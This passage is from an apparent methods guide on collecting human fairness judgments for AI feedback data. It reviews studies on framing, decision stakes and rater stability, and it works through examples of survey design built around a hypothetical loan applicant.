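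Afterwards, workers rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by 0.33 standard deviations. If you picked one worker from each group at random, the one who had seen the analyst's predictions would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations when workers rated whether their own bank should use the predictor.

The label made no clear difference until workers saw a mistake. After the first error, workers rated the model's fairness 0.34 standard deviations below the analyst's. Biased errors widened the gap, while Mok and colleagues found no statistically significant difference after an unbiased first error. People may still be harsher on algorithms after unbiased errors, since the estimated gaps in that case ran from 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations across the four questions. Each of these comparisons used only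 about half the workers, so the experiment was too small to tell a gap of that size from no gap.

Some workers' comments were forgiving towards the human analyst. Praise appeared in 11 of the 44 classifiable comments about the analyst, compared with 2 of the 34 about the model. Two people described the analyst as fair even though everyone they had seen the analyst wrongly mark down was a woman.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring and found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. People were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. The researchers also report that a company got less credit when its algorithm, rather than its employees, reduced gender inequality.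 These results fit better with Choi and Chao's finding that people who lost out judged an AI system less harshly than a manager.

The two results may not conflict, because outrage depends heavily on motive. Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged when a machine discriminates because they do not believe it can want to. Rating a prediction's fairness does not require a view about motive, and people may find errors less excusable in a machine that they expect to be consistent.

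If that is right, a label saying who made a decision sometimes gives raters relevant information. Mok's workers saw every prediction and result, so the label "analyst" gave them no further information about accuracy. But in a story about a company that turns down women, "a manager did it" suggests a prejudice that "an algorithm did it" does not, and prejudice is a good reason to judge a decision more harshly. Before treating the label as irrelevant, a researcher should consider what raters will infer from it.

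### The alternative on offer

Fairness questions often ask people to compare two options, and the option used for comparison can matter as much as the wording. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed 4,378 US parents, weighted to represent the country. Each parent read about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every pupil who needed one. The district was considering replacing its current method of choosing pupils with an algorithm that predicts who will have to repeat ninth grade. The researchers randomly varied the current method and asked whether it or the algorithm was fairer. Every method considered family finances and school performance, but some defined them more precisely than others.

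The last column of the table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each share into a lead for the algorithm.

| Current method | Parents who called the algorithm fairer | Algorithm's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% | 1.45 points |
| Simple rule, such as an income cut-off | 61% | 0.45 points |
| Counsellors' judgment or parents' requests | 54–56% | about 0.2 points |

Support for the algorithm varies by 27 percentage points, but that could happen without anyone changing their mind about it. One fixed set of scores, with the algorithm at the top and the lottery far below, reproduces every row. Parents who explained their dislike of the lottery mostly said that it could give a tutor to a child who didn't need one and miss a child who did.

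The alternative also affected how much parents' choices differed by education. Between 80% and 83% of parents at every level of education chose the algorithm over the lottery. But 70% of parents with a college degree chose it over parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with a high school education or less. Many in the less educated group thought that parents know things about their children that are missing from data. The researchers also varied the racial make-up of the district, but this made no difference.

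Changing the alternative therefore changes the question, which is misleading only if the record omits the alternative. For example, "81% of parents think the algorithm is fair" would be a false summary of this survey because it leaves out the alternative.

### Adding facts to the case

Johnson and Zhang then told the same parents that the algorithm had no past records for pupils who had moved between districts, so it wrongly rated them as low need, and that many of these pupils came from poorer families. Before hearing this, 63% of parents had called the algorithm fairer, and afterwards 43% said the district should use it.

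Much of the 20-point drop was probably a reaction to the new fact, but the question had also changed, from which method was fairer to which one the district should use. This change may have mattered, because roughly one in ten of the parents who had first preferred the current method seem to have switched to the algorithm after reading that it was biased. Of the parents who had first called the algorithm fairer, 37% now opposed it, which leaves about 40% of the whole sample still in favour. The other 3 points or so of support must come from parents who switched. Some of them may have thought parents' requests were fairer but the algorithm was more practical, and others may have answered carelessly.

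Background information about society can affect people's judgments in ways that don't show up in an average. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) gave 716 people in the US a story about a company whose hiring algorithm scored Black applicants below equally qualified white ones. Half of them first read two paragraphs about the history of racial discrimination in hiring. Separately, a third of the participants read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, another third read this along with a warning that it could repeat human biases, and the rest read no explanation.

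On average, neither the history nor the explanations changed how fair people thought the algorithm was. But the history moved the ratings of white participants and those of everyone else in opposite directions. The table shows the regression's predicted average ratings of how fair the algorithm's scores were, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | −1.32 | −1.59 |
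| All other participants | −1.56 | −1.17 |

The two groups' shifts almost cancel out. The 0.66-point difference between their reactions has stronger statistical support than either group's shift alone.

Surprisingly, reading about a history of discrimination against Black applicants made participants from minorities *more* positive about an algorithm that discriminates against Black applicants. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how biased people have been can make an algorithm look objective by comparison. If so, the paragraphs worked partly by changing what participants compared the algorithm to.

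The history paragraphs do not seem to have taught participants much. Participants already agreed strongly that hiring was racially unjust, and those who had read the history did not agree significantly more. So the added facts probably worked by bringing something to mind, which is closer to a framing effect than to learning. Other researchers could use the same check. If added text changes people's ratings but not their beliefs about the case, they probably learned nothing from it.

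Facts about what an algorithm does have much larger effects. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments with 1,193 people in total. The experiments described a hiring or bail algorithm that either favoured groups who had historically faced discrimination, favoured historically privileged groups, or treated everyone equally. A fourth version didn't say how the algorithm treated different groups. The descriptions left out the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory", so participants reacted to the algorithm's behaviour rather than to a loaded label.

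The algorithm's behaviour accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, excluding variation explained by the experiment's other factors. In both cases people rated equal treatment as fairest. Again, telling them that the system around the algorithm was unjust made no significant difference. In the hiring experiment, liberals and conservatives drew different conclusions from the same fact. The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups.

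Groups often differ in their base rates, meaning how common a disease or a default is in each group, and this can make a system more accurate for one group than another even if nobody has treated either group unfairly. Because base rates are hard to interpret, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, instead told respondents how accurate a cancer-detection system was when trained on one race alone. They also varied how much training data each race had. In one question, the accuracy was 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, with three times as much data for Race A. Respondents then rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7: one was 88% accurate for both races, one was 83% accurate for both, and one was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

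When respondents saw equal accuracy figures or no figures, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races. When they saw a gap, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept it. This preference was clearer when the race with the *lower* accuracy had more data, so a shortage of data could not explain the gap. Respondents seem to have considered why the gap existed and accepted it more readily when it seemed to come from the difficulty of the task.

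This is good evidence that people can use relevant facts sensibly, but part of the pattern is hard to defend. A system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for Race B than one that keeps the gap, and no worse for Race A, yet respondents tended to rate it as less fair. The evidence for this part is weaker, and some comparisons fall short of the usual 5% threshold. Respondents may have doubted that anyone could build such a system. Tong and colleagues also suggest anchoring, meaning that people judged the final systems against the first figures they saw. Most of the 85 respondents had some technical training, so they were not a lay sample. They remained from 380 people who began the survey, after the researchers removed, among others, those who gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions.

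### Whether people who move have a view

These experiments may mean that people have no real view about fairness. A small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives some support for this. In it, 15 people's ratings of harm differed by an average of 17.7 points out of 100 between two equivalent wordings, although the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs of wordings.

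The obvious reply is that some of the added facts were relevant. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) hypothesizes that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works. If that is correct, a parent who supports the tutoring algorithm because it finds the neediest children would be inconsistent not to reconsider after learning that it misses many of them.

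This reply works for the tutoring news and for what the hiring algorithm did, but not for the gap between the analyst and the model, and probably not for the paragraphs about history. In those cases ratings changed without any new fact to justify the change.

Wording and labels changed people's judgments only within limits, so even there "no real view" is too strong. Workers rejected body weight as a predictor of loan repayment whether they saw text or a plot, and both groups in the hiring experiment rated the biased algorithm as unfair with and without the history. Someone can be certain that a bank should ignore an applicant's weight and still be unsure about age. The experiments are consistent with people having firm views about clear cases and constructed preferences about closer ones, but we can't tell from the averages how common each is.

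### Comparing two versions of one question

A developer can look for these problems before collecting any data. Suppose a team has two drafts of a feedback question. The first reads:

> A credit analyst turned down Ana's application for a $5,000 loan. The analyst approves 58 of every 100 applicants. Ana missed two payments on another loan last year. She asks an AI model whether the decision was fair. Reply A says it was, and reply B says it was not. Which reply is better?

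The second reads:

> An algorithm rejected Ana's application for a $5,000 loan. The algorithm refuses 42 of every 100 applicants. Ana missed two payments on another loan last year, while she was in hospital. She asks an AI model whether the decision was fair. Reply A says that it was not, and reply B says that it was. Which reply is fairer to Ana?

A difference between two drafts is irrelevant if someone who had read one would learn nothing from the other. If they would learn something, the next question is whether a rater who saw both drafts side by side could reasonably give the difference as a reason for answering differently.

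| Difference | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Turned down" or "rejected" | Irrelevant | The outcome is the same |
| "Approves 58" or "refuses 42" | Irrelevant | Each figure implies the other |
| Order of the two replies | Irrelevant | The replies are the same |
| Analyst or algorithm | Depends on the purpose | Irrelevant to whether missed payments justify a refusal, but relevant if raters should consider motive or the chance to appeal |
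| Stay in hospital | Relevant | It may explain the missed payments and change how well they predict future ones |
| "Better" or "fairer to Ana" | A different question | The second wording asks raters to take Ana's side |

If raters answer the two drafts differently, the team can't tell which of the six differences was responsible. The team should keep the first draft as a baseline and write a second version that changes only the verb, the statistic and the order of the replies. A third version should add only the stay in hospital. If the team wants to know the effect of the label on the decider, it should test that in a separate version. It should cut the phrase "fairer to Ana".

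Suppose the team then assigns 100 raters to each version at random. The reply that calls the refusal fair wins 60% of the votes in the baseline, 52% in the reworded version and 30% in the version with the hospital. The 8-point drop would be a framing effect if it were real, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The team would need around 600 raters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points. The 30-point drop is much too large to be chance, but the team should not count it as an error, because they had decided before anyone answered that a hospital stay was a good reason to judge the case differently.

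## Check what is being decided and how much is at stake

Both drafts of the question about Ana concerned a $5,000 loan. Feedback datasets usually cover a wider range of decisions. One prompt may be about who should choose tonight's film, and the next about whether a parole board treated a prisoner fairly. If people apply the same standards to both, a developer can study fairness on easy, harmless prompts and apply the findings to serious ones. Here "stakes" means how much a bad decision would harm the person it concerns, not what the rater stands to gain.

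### Matching people to a measure

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked whether people favour different group fairness measures in different domains. On Mechanical Turk, 100 participants judged algorithms that predict whether defendants will reoffend, and 100 judged algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people of different races and sexes, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms with the same overall accuracy. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why.

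The researchers then inferred which of four measures best fitted each person's choices. In their simulations, this took at least 600 answers per person with random questions. The researchers needed only about 20 because software chose each question based on the previous answers.

The software starts by giving each measure a 25% chance of being the one the participant follows. It calculates how likely each answer is under each measure with a formula of the same form as Bradley-Terry, using an algorithm's inequality on that measure in place of a reply's reward. Suppose someone who cares about equal approval rates would pick algorithm 1 as more discriminatory 70% of the time, while someone who follows any of the other measures would pick it 50% of the time. If the participant picks algorithm 1, the probability that they follow equal approval rates rises from 25% to 32%. Eight such answers in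 a row would raise it above 80%, the level at which the researchers counted a match. After every answer, the software searches 9,262 possible questions for one that should distinguish well between the remaining measures.

In these scenarios the algorithm flags people as high risk instead of approving them, so "equal approval rates" becomes equal shares flagged.

| What must be equal across groups | Crime: participants matched | Skin cancer: participants matched |
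|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | 80% | 73% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 0% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Share of real cases missed | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

In the crime scenario, a wrong flag can lengthen a defendant's sentence, while a missed reoffender may harm somebody else. In the cancer scenario, both errors harm the patient, through needless treatment or a lower chance of survival. Srivastava and colleagues therefore predicted that most people would want equal false-positive or false-negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine, but equal flagging rates were clearly the most popular choice in both.

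Equal flagging is the only one of the four measures that participants can check without looking at what really happened, so some may have chosen it because it was easy. To test this, the researchers gave 20 people per scenario a version that calculated and displayed all four measures. Equal flagging still fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe this as a majority in both scenarios, but 9 of 20 is not a majority. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, so the domain may matter more when people can see the alternatives.

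In a follow-up with 50 people per scenario, Srivastava and colleagues replaced equal flagging with two other measures. Now 50% of participants in the crime scenario and 52% in the cancer scenario matched none of the measures. The researchers take this as support for their main result, and it probably is some support. But they also used the display with the calculated measures this time, and splitting the starting probability across five measures instead of four makes a match slightly harder.

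The people who did match a measure largely fit the original predictions. In the crime scenario, 32% matched equal false-positive rates, 18% matched equal false-negative rates, and nobody matched equal overall error. In the cancer scenario, equal overall error was the most common match, at 28%. Whether the two domains look alike therefore depends partly on which measures the researcher includes. A match shows only that a measure predicted someone's choices better than the others on the list, and the person may not believe in it.

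### Accuracy against equality

Srivastava and colleagues studied stakes in a separate survey. Participants chose the morally most desirable of three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The researchers compared predicting skin cancer with predicting how severe someone's flu will be, and setting a prison sentence with setting bail. In both pairs, people gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high.

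The table gives a reason to doubt that this is a general rule. Algorithm 3 is less accurate than algorithm 1 for both women and men, so neither group benefits from its equality. Someone who rejects it for cancer screening may care a great deal about equality but not want more women misdiagnosed. Algorithm 2 is the most accurate of the three for women, so a preference for it would be better evidence that people will give up some accuracy for equality.

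The scenarios differ in more than stakes. Doctors use the cancer prediction to plan treatment, whereas patients use the flu prediction to decide whether to see a doctor. The prison algorithm predicts reoffending, while the bail algorithm predicts whether a defendant will come to court. A mistake described in the prison question could let someone commit a serious crime, but the only harm described in the bail question is that a defendant needlessly has to put up $2,000. People who chose accuracy for prison may have been thinking about victims, who don't appear in the bail question.

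### Housing, tuition and ventilators

In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) separated severity from domain more carefully. They asked 747 US workers on Mechanical Turk which of two invented people should receive a service. Each worker answered ten questions about one service, which was in either social work or COVID-19 care and was either vital or merely useful.

Their method, conjoint analysis, uses many choices between people who differ in several ways at once to estimate how much each attribute matters. Software gave each invented person a random age, race, occupation, criminal history, upbringing, state of health, political affiliation and number of children. Because it chose each attribute independently, the 70-year-olds had, on average, the same jobs, health and criminal records as the 20-year-olds. If 70-year-olds got a service less often, their age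 was the reason. The basic result for an attribute is how often people with it got the service, which would be 50% of the time if the attribute made no difference.

For tuition assistance, 70-year-olds won about 40% of the time. The true penalty for being 70 was larger, because in about a third of these pairs both people were 70, so one of them had to win. Against a younger person, 70-year-olds would have won roughly 35% of the time.

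The effect of age changed direction between services:

| | High severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|
| Social work | Housing: favoured the old | Tuition: favoured the young |
| COVID-19 | Life-saving treatment: favoured the young | Pain relief: favoured the old |

Neither severity nor domain predicts this pattern. Raising the severity helps older people in social work but hurts them in COVID-19 care. One possible explanation is that people considered how many years someone would benefit from a degree or a saved life, whereas pain and homelessness are bad at any age. Hannan and colleagues did not test this, and they point out that the results would have been hard to predict.

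Some preferences were steadier. For all four services, workers favoured people with children and people with no criminal record, and they preferred people with a non-violent record to people with a violent one. They also favoured members of their own party, with Democrats giving almost 10% more to fellow Democrats and Republicans around 5% more to fellow Republicans.

Half the workers chose who should get the service, and the other half chose who should lose it. Either way, one person ends up with the service and the other without it. The difference between the two groups' choices was statistically significant for tuition (p < 0.001) and pain relief (p = 0.03), but not for life-saving treatment (p = 0.11) or housing (p = 0.14). For example, workers giving tuition favoured people without a criminal record more than workers taking it away did.

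The results don't establish that wording matters only when little is at stake, though the researchers leave that possibility open. The results for pain relief and life-saving treatment are close, and the fact that only one falls below the 5% threshold doesn't show that they differ. The life-saving versions also differed in more than wording, since one involved giving a new treatment and the other involved taking away a ventilator. Only the tuition result remains significant after correcting for the eight wording tests that the researchers ran.

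### A house or a holiday

Rasel and colleagues summarise an experiment that varied the stakes within a single domain by changing what a loan was for. It found no evidence that stakes influenced fairness ratings. They also cite a study in which people who saw more risk tended to prefer equality of opportunity, which in lending requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. That preference is hard to reconcile with the shift towards accuracy in the cancer and prison questions.

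*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports the loan experiment. The 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim, who wanted to buy a house in some versions and go on holiday in others. The versions also differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether a person oversaw the algorithm and whether Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the stakes at 1.70 for the house and 0.38 for the holiday.

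The purpose of the loan made no significant difference to the average rating of the procedure or of the information Kim received. The researchers' planned tests examined only whether stakes changed the effects of explanations, oversight and appeals. The data were about seven times more probable if stakes did not change those effects than if they did. This comparison does not measure the evidence against an overall effect of stakes on the ratings.

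One item in the procedure rating did change a great deal with the purpose of the loan. Participants thought the information the bank had used, such as income, education and number of dependents, was less adequate when the loan was for a holiday. The loan's purpose accounted for about 25% of the variation in this item, excluding variation explained by the other factors. The procedure score averages seven items, so a one-point change in one item changes the score by only 0.14 points. Yurrita and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the effect is too large to dismiss as chance. Perhaps participants felt that a bank has less right to ask about someone's children when the loan is for a holiday.

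The null result covers only refusals of one kind of loan, and each participant saw only one version, which the researchers think may have weakened the effect. This isn't enough to conclude that stakes are irrelevant to fairness judgments.

### Changing the stakes and nothing else

Stakes are hard to isolate because a weightier decision is usually a different decision. Consider what changes between recommending a film and granting parole:

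| | Film | Parole |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad decision | A dull evening | Years in prison, or a new crime |
| Kind of error | Suggesting a film the viewer dislikes | Holding someone safe, or releasing someone dangerous |
| Who is harmed | The viewer | The prisoner or a future victim |
| What people think relevant | Taste | Guilt, remorse, public safety |

If people judge hiring and bail decisions differently, any of the differences in the table could be the reason, and so could competition. Lima and colleagues point out that employers choose between applicants, so favouring one means another misses out on an interview, whereas releasing one defendant on bail does not directly affect the next.

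Surveys that cover several domains have this problem. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review, lists a survey by Araujo and colleagues of 958 people in the Netherlands, which covered high- and low-stakes uses in news, health and justice. According to Yurrita and colleagues, the survey's conclusion was that people may see algorithms as fairer than human experts only for high-impact decisions in health and justice, so the finding concerns stakes and domain together.

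Domain can matter even when all the stakes are high. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, offered 777 people in the US the same kinds of trade-off in prison sentencing, mortgages, medical insurance and hiring. The trade-offs people accepted depended heavily on the domain. When they chose between less bias and more accuracy, the bias favoured brunettes, so it is risky to apply their answers to race or sex. People also preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one in three of the four domains, but not clearly in the fourth. Very different stakes can also produce similar answers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 56% of people found algorithmic risk assessment for parole unacceptable, and 57% said the same of automated résumé screening.

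Economists have the cleanest experiments because they can change a sum of money and nothing else. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In both games, one player proposes how to split a sum with another. The other player can refuse the split in the ultimatum game, which leaves both with nothing, but has no say in the dictator game.

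Larger sums barely changed the share players offered in the ultimatum game (0.02 standard deviations), but reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations in the dictator game. This means a random dictator-game player with a small sum would offer a bigger share than one with a large sum about 54% of the time. The drop was larger in studies with a wider gap between the sums. But unlike someone judging Kim's loan, these players had their own money at stake. They may have offered a smaller share because giving away the same share of a larger sum costs more, not because their idea of what is fair changed.

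Recent work has not closed this gap. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) varied stakes experimentally, but it measured how much 52 people relied on an AI system's advice. Those with more at stake followed wrong advice more often and performed no better. This is a reason to doubt that people automatically judge more carefully when a case is serious, though it isn't evidence about fairness judgments.

A better test would keep Ana's loan, her record and the bank's rules the same and change only what happens to her if the bank refuses. In one version, another bank has already offered her the same terms, and in the other, she will lose her flat. Even then, a difference between the answers to the two versions might not be a framing effect, since some people think need is relevant to fairness.

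### Grave and trivial prompts in one dataset

A result from one setting is a reasonable first guess about another when both involve the same kind of good and the same possible errors, and the same people bear those errors. Evidence about home loans is probably useful for predicting judgments about car loans, but much less useful for parole. The reversals in the effect of age suggest that a prediction from another setting can get even the direction of a preference wrong. The preference for people with no criminal record held across all four services, but the researchers had to test all four to find that out.

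A developer therefore cannot make up for a shortage of judgments about prison or medical care by collecting many judgments about films and restaurant bills. An overall score can hide the shortage. Suppose 90% of a dataset's prompts are trivial and 10% are grave, and a reward model agrees with raters on 95% of the trivial ones and 50% of the grave ones. Its overall agreement is 90.5%, although it does no better than chance on the grave prompts.

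The team should therefore label each prompt separately for what is being decided, who would be harmed by a mistake and how serious the harm would be. A single "high-stakes" tag would group housing with ventilators, and averaging the results would hide opposite preferences about age. The team should then report results for each kind of decision and collect extra judgments for serious categories that have few. Tests of wording need to include both trivial and high-stakes prompts, because the tuition result doesn't rule out that trivial prompts are more sensitive to wording. Tests that repeat questions need the same range, since judgments about harder cases may also be less stable over time.

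## Ask the same person the same question again

Most of the experiments on wording and stakes compared different people who each answered once, so they can't show how often one rater would change their answer to the same question two days later. Developers seldom check this either. Some chatbot data contain repeats, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the more widely used feedback datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

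The best evidence comes from two studies in which lay people chose which of two invented patients should receive a donor kidney. The participants weren't asked what was "fair", but a judgment about who should get a scarce good such as a kidney is close to a lay fairness judgment about outcomes.

### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. They varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They excluded people who gave fewer than 300 answers,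 leaving 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

Here are two of the repeated pairs from the second study:

| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
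| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Response stability, the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent answer, averaged 99.0% for the easy pair and 86.4% for the hard one. It was at least 99% for the other easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the other controversial ones. In the first study, only one pair turned out to be controversial, and its stability was 89.7%.

In the easy pair, nearly everything favours patient A. In the hard pair, B would gain more years of life, but A has waited longer and has someone to look after. The patients differ in all five features in both pairs, so the number of differences can't explain why the second is hard.

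Participants varied widely around these averages. On the hard pair in the table, 15 never changed their answer, while four split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Careless clicking does not seem to explain much of this. On each of the three controversial pairs, participants took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. In the second study, they also had to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

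### Two measures of stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, now with eight features per patient, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers used two measures. The first is response stability:

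response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer / times they saw the pair

On average, answers departed from the person's usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. (The sentence that introduces the measure in the paper describes the share of answers that *deviate* from the usual one, but the formula and the results use the share that match.)

The second measure, model stability, draws on all 60 answers in a session. From these answers the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each feature a weight, such as how much an extra child counts in a patient's favour. They did this separately for every session, then had the models from two sessions predict the same person's choices on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is how often the predictions agree, corrected for chance:

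model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two models agree on 82% of the pairs, and each picks the left-hand patient half the time. Two models that picked at random would agree on 50%, so model stability is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. (The full formula averages over random sets of pairs, and counts two models that always choose the same side as agreeing perfectly.)

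It is tempting to interpret low model stability as a change in someone's values, but sixty answers leave the weights uncertain. Even a person who never wavered would produce somewhat different models in different sessions. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by simulating a participant who always followed one fixed rule, which put time on the waiting list first. In their second study, they compared the agreement between models from different sessions of the simulated participant, from different sessions of one real participant, and from different participants:

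| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Simulated participant, two sessions | 88.6% |
| Real participant, two sessions | 79.6% |
| Two different participants | 73.4% |

Real participants fell about 20 points short of perfect agreement with themselves, but the simulated participant fell 11 points short even though nothing about it changed. Random flips could account for much of the remaining 9 points, since they also change the fitted weights. Even so, a person's models from different days agreed with each other surprisingly little, only about 6 points more than with a stranger's.

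The chance correction in the larger study does not remove this uncertainty either. But Keswani and colleagues found that model stability was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Uncertainty from having only 60 answers should not grow with the gap between sessions, so this is weak evidence of real drift.

### Close calls and changeable people

Both studies found that people changed their answers more often on pairs that were close calls for them personally. The researchers used each person's fitted weights to score every patient, as the Bradley-Terry model scores replies, and treated a pair as more difficult when the gap between its two scores was smaller. Across the controversial pairs in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the correlation between this gap and the stability of people's answers was 0.54.

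People who drew on more features were also less stable. Keswani and colleagues measured feature use with entropy, which is zero when one feature decides everything and highest when all eight matter equally. Their regression predicts that someone who weighs four features equally will be about 8 points less stable than someone who weighs two equally. Longer response times were also associated with lower stability, but more weakly.

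I expect some of these links would appear even if people were clicking at random. Random answers produce small weights of similar size for every feature, so a random clicker seems to use all eight features and to find every pair difficult. The smaller study partly guards against this, because it rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size and still found the link to difficulty.

Keswani and colleagues then split their participants at the median on each measure, which gives four groups. "Unstable" here only means less stable than the typical participant.

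| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they used the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at first, fewer over time |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with changing weights |

The 153 people who were unstable on both measures also answered faster than the 55 who had unstable answers but stable models. Their speed is consistent with less careful answering, although the researchers also consider that these people may have treated each pair as a separate problem.

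Models predicted some groups' choices better than others. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and tested it on choices it had not seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a version of GPT-2, an old language model, trained on everybody's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group. For the least stable group, the neural network's errors also increased with the number of choices since training, and the increase was clear in three of four tests.

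Part of the 0.16 gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, even a model that knows all their usual answers will be wrong 14% of the time. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the researchers formed the groups partly by how consistently a model could fit the same people's choices.

### From stability to disagreement

A developer who asks each question twice will naturally measure the share of questions on which the two answers differ. This share is not a direct measure of response stability, and it is larger than the share of unusual answers.

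Suppose every rater gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is the usual one, which happens 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time.

People vary in stability, which lowers this figure. If one rater has a stability of 100% and another has 72%, their average is still 86%, but the first never disagrees with herself and the second does so 40% of the time, for an average of 20%. The spread in this example is close to the standard deviation of 14 points on the hard kidney pair, so two random answers from the same rater to that pair would differ about 20% of the time.

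That is fairly good compared with other research. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people chose again between risky options they had valued almost equally, and 29.2% of the choices changed. The paper describes reversal rates of up to a third as common.

The number of repeats also affects measured stability. With only two answers, a rater's stability is 100% if they match and 50% if they don't. If 20% of pairs of answers differ, average stability is 90%, although the same raters would score 86% over many repeats. Anyone who reports a stability figure should therefore say how many times each rater saw each question.

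### Planning a repeat check

Suppose a team has raters answer 500 questions like Ana's a second time, and 75 of the answers change, or 15%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 500) = 0.031

or about 3 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 12% and 18%. To halve the margin, the team would need four times as many repeats. If only 100 of the 500 questions concern serious matters such as prison or medical care, the margin for those is about 7 points.

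This calculation treats the 500 repeats as independent, but a few changeable raters can account for many of the changes. If 50 raters repeat ten questions each, and changes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about 4.3 points. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) had two answers from each respondent and adjusted their standard errors for this. For a fixed number of repeats, it is better to have many raters repeat a few questions each.

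The team should include easy questions as well as hard ones. A pilot can help identify the hard ones, because people tend to change their own answers on the questions where they disagree with each other. Keswani and colleagues chose their repeated pairs this way from 17 candidates, after a pilot with 67 people. But if hard questions are more common in the check than in the real prompts, the check will overstate how often answers change across the dataset. Suppose answers change 20% of the time on hard questions and 2% on easy ones. A check with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 11%, but if only a tenth of the real prompts are hard, the rate for the whole dataset is 3.8%.

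A gap of about two days between showings seems reasonable. Both kidney studies also repeated pairs within a session, which is worth copying. If answers change 12% of the time within an hour and 15% after two days, most of the instability does not come from the longer gap.

The order of the replies should vary as well. A rater who always picks the left-hand reply will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict himself every time it is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people to rate how similar two AI responses were, repeated pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Randomizing the order also lets the team compare repeats that kept the order with repeats that swapped it, which separates the effect of position from other changes. Changing incidental details such as names may also help, as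 long as the new name does not suggest a different sex or ethnicity.

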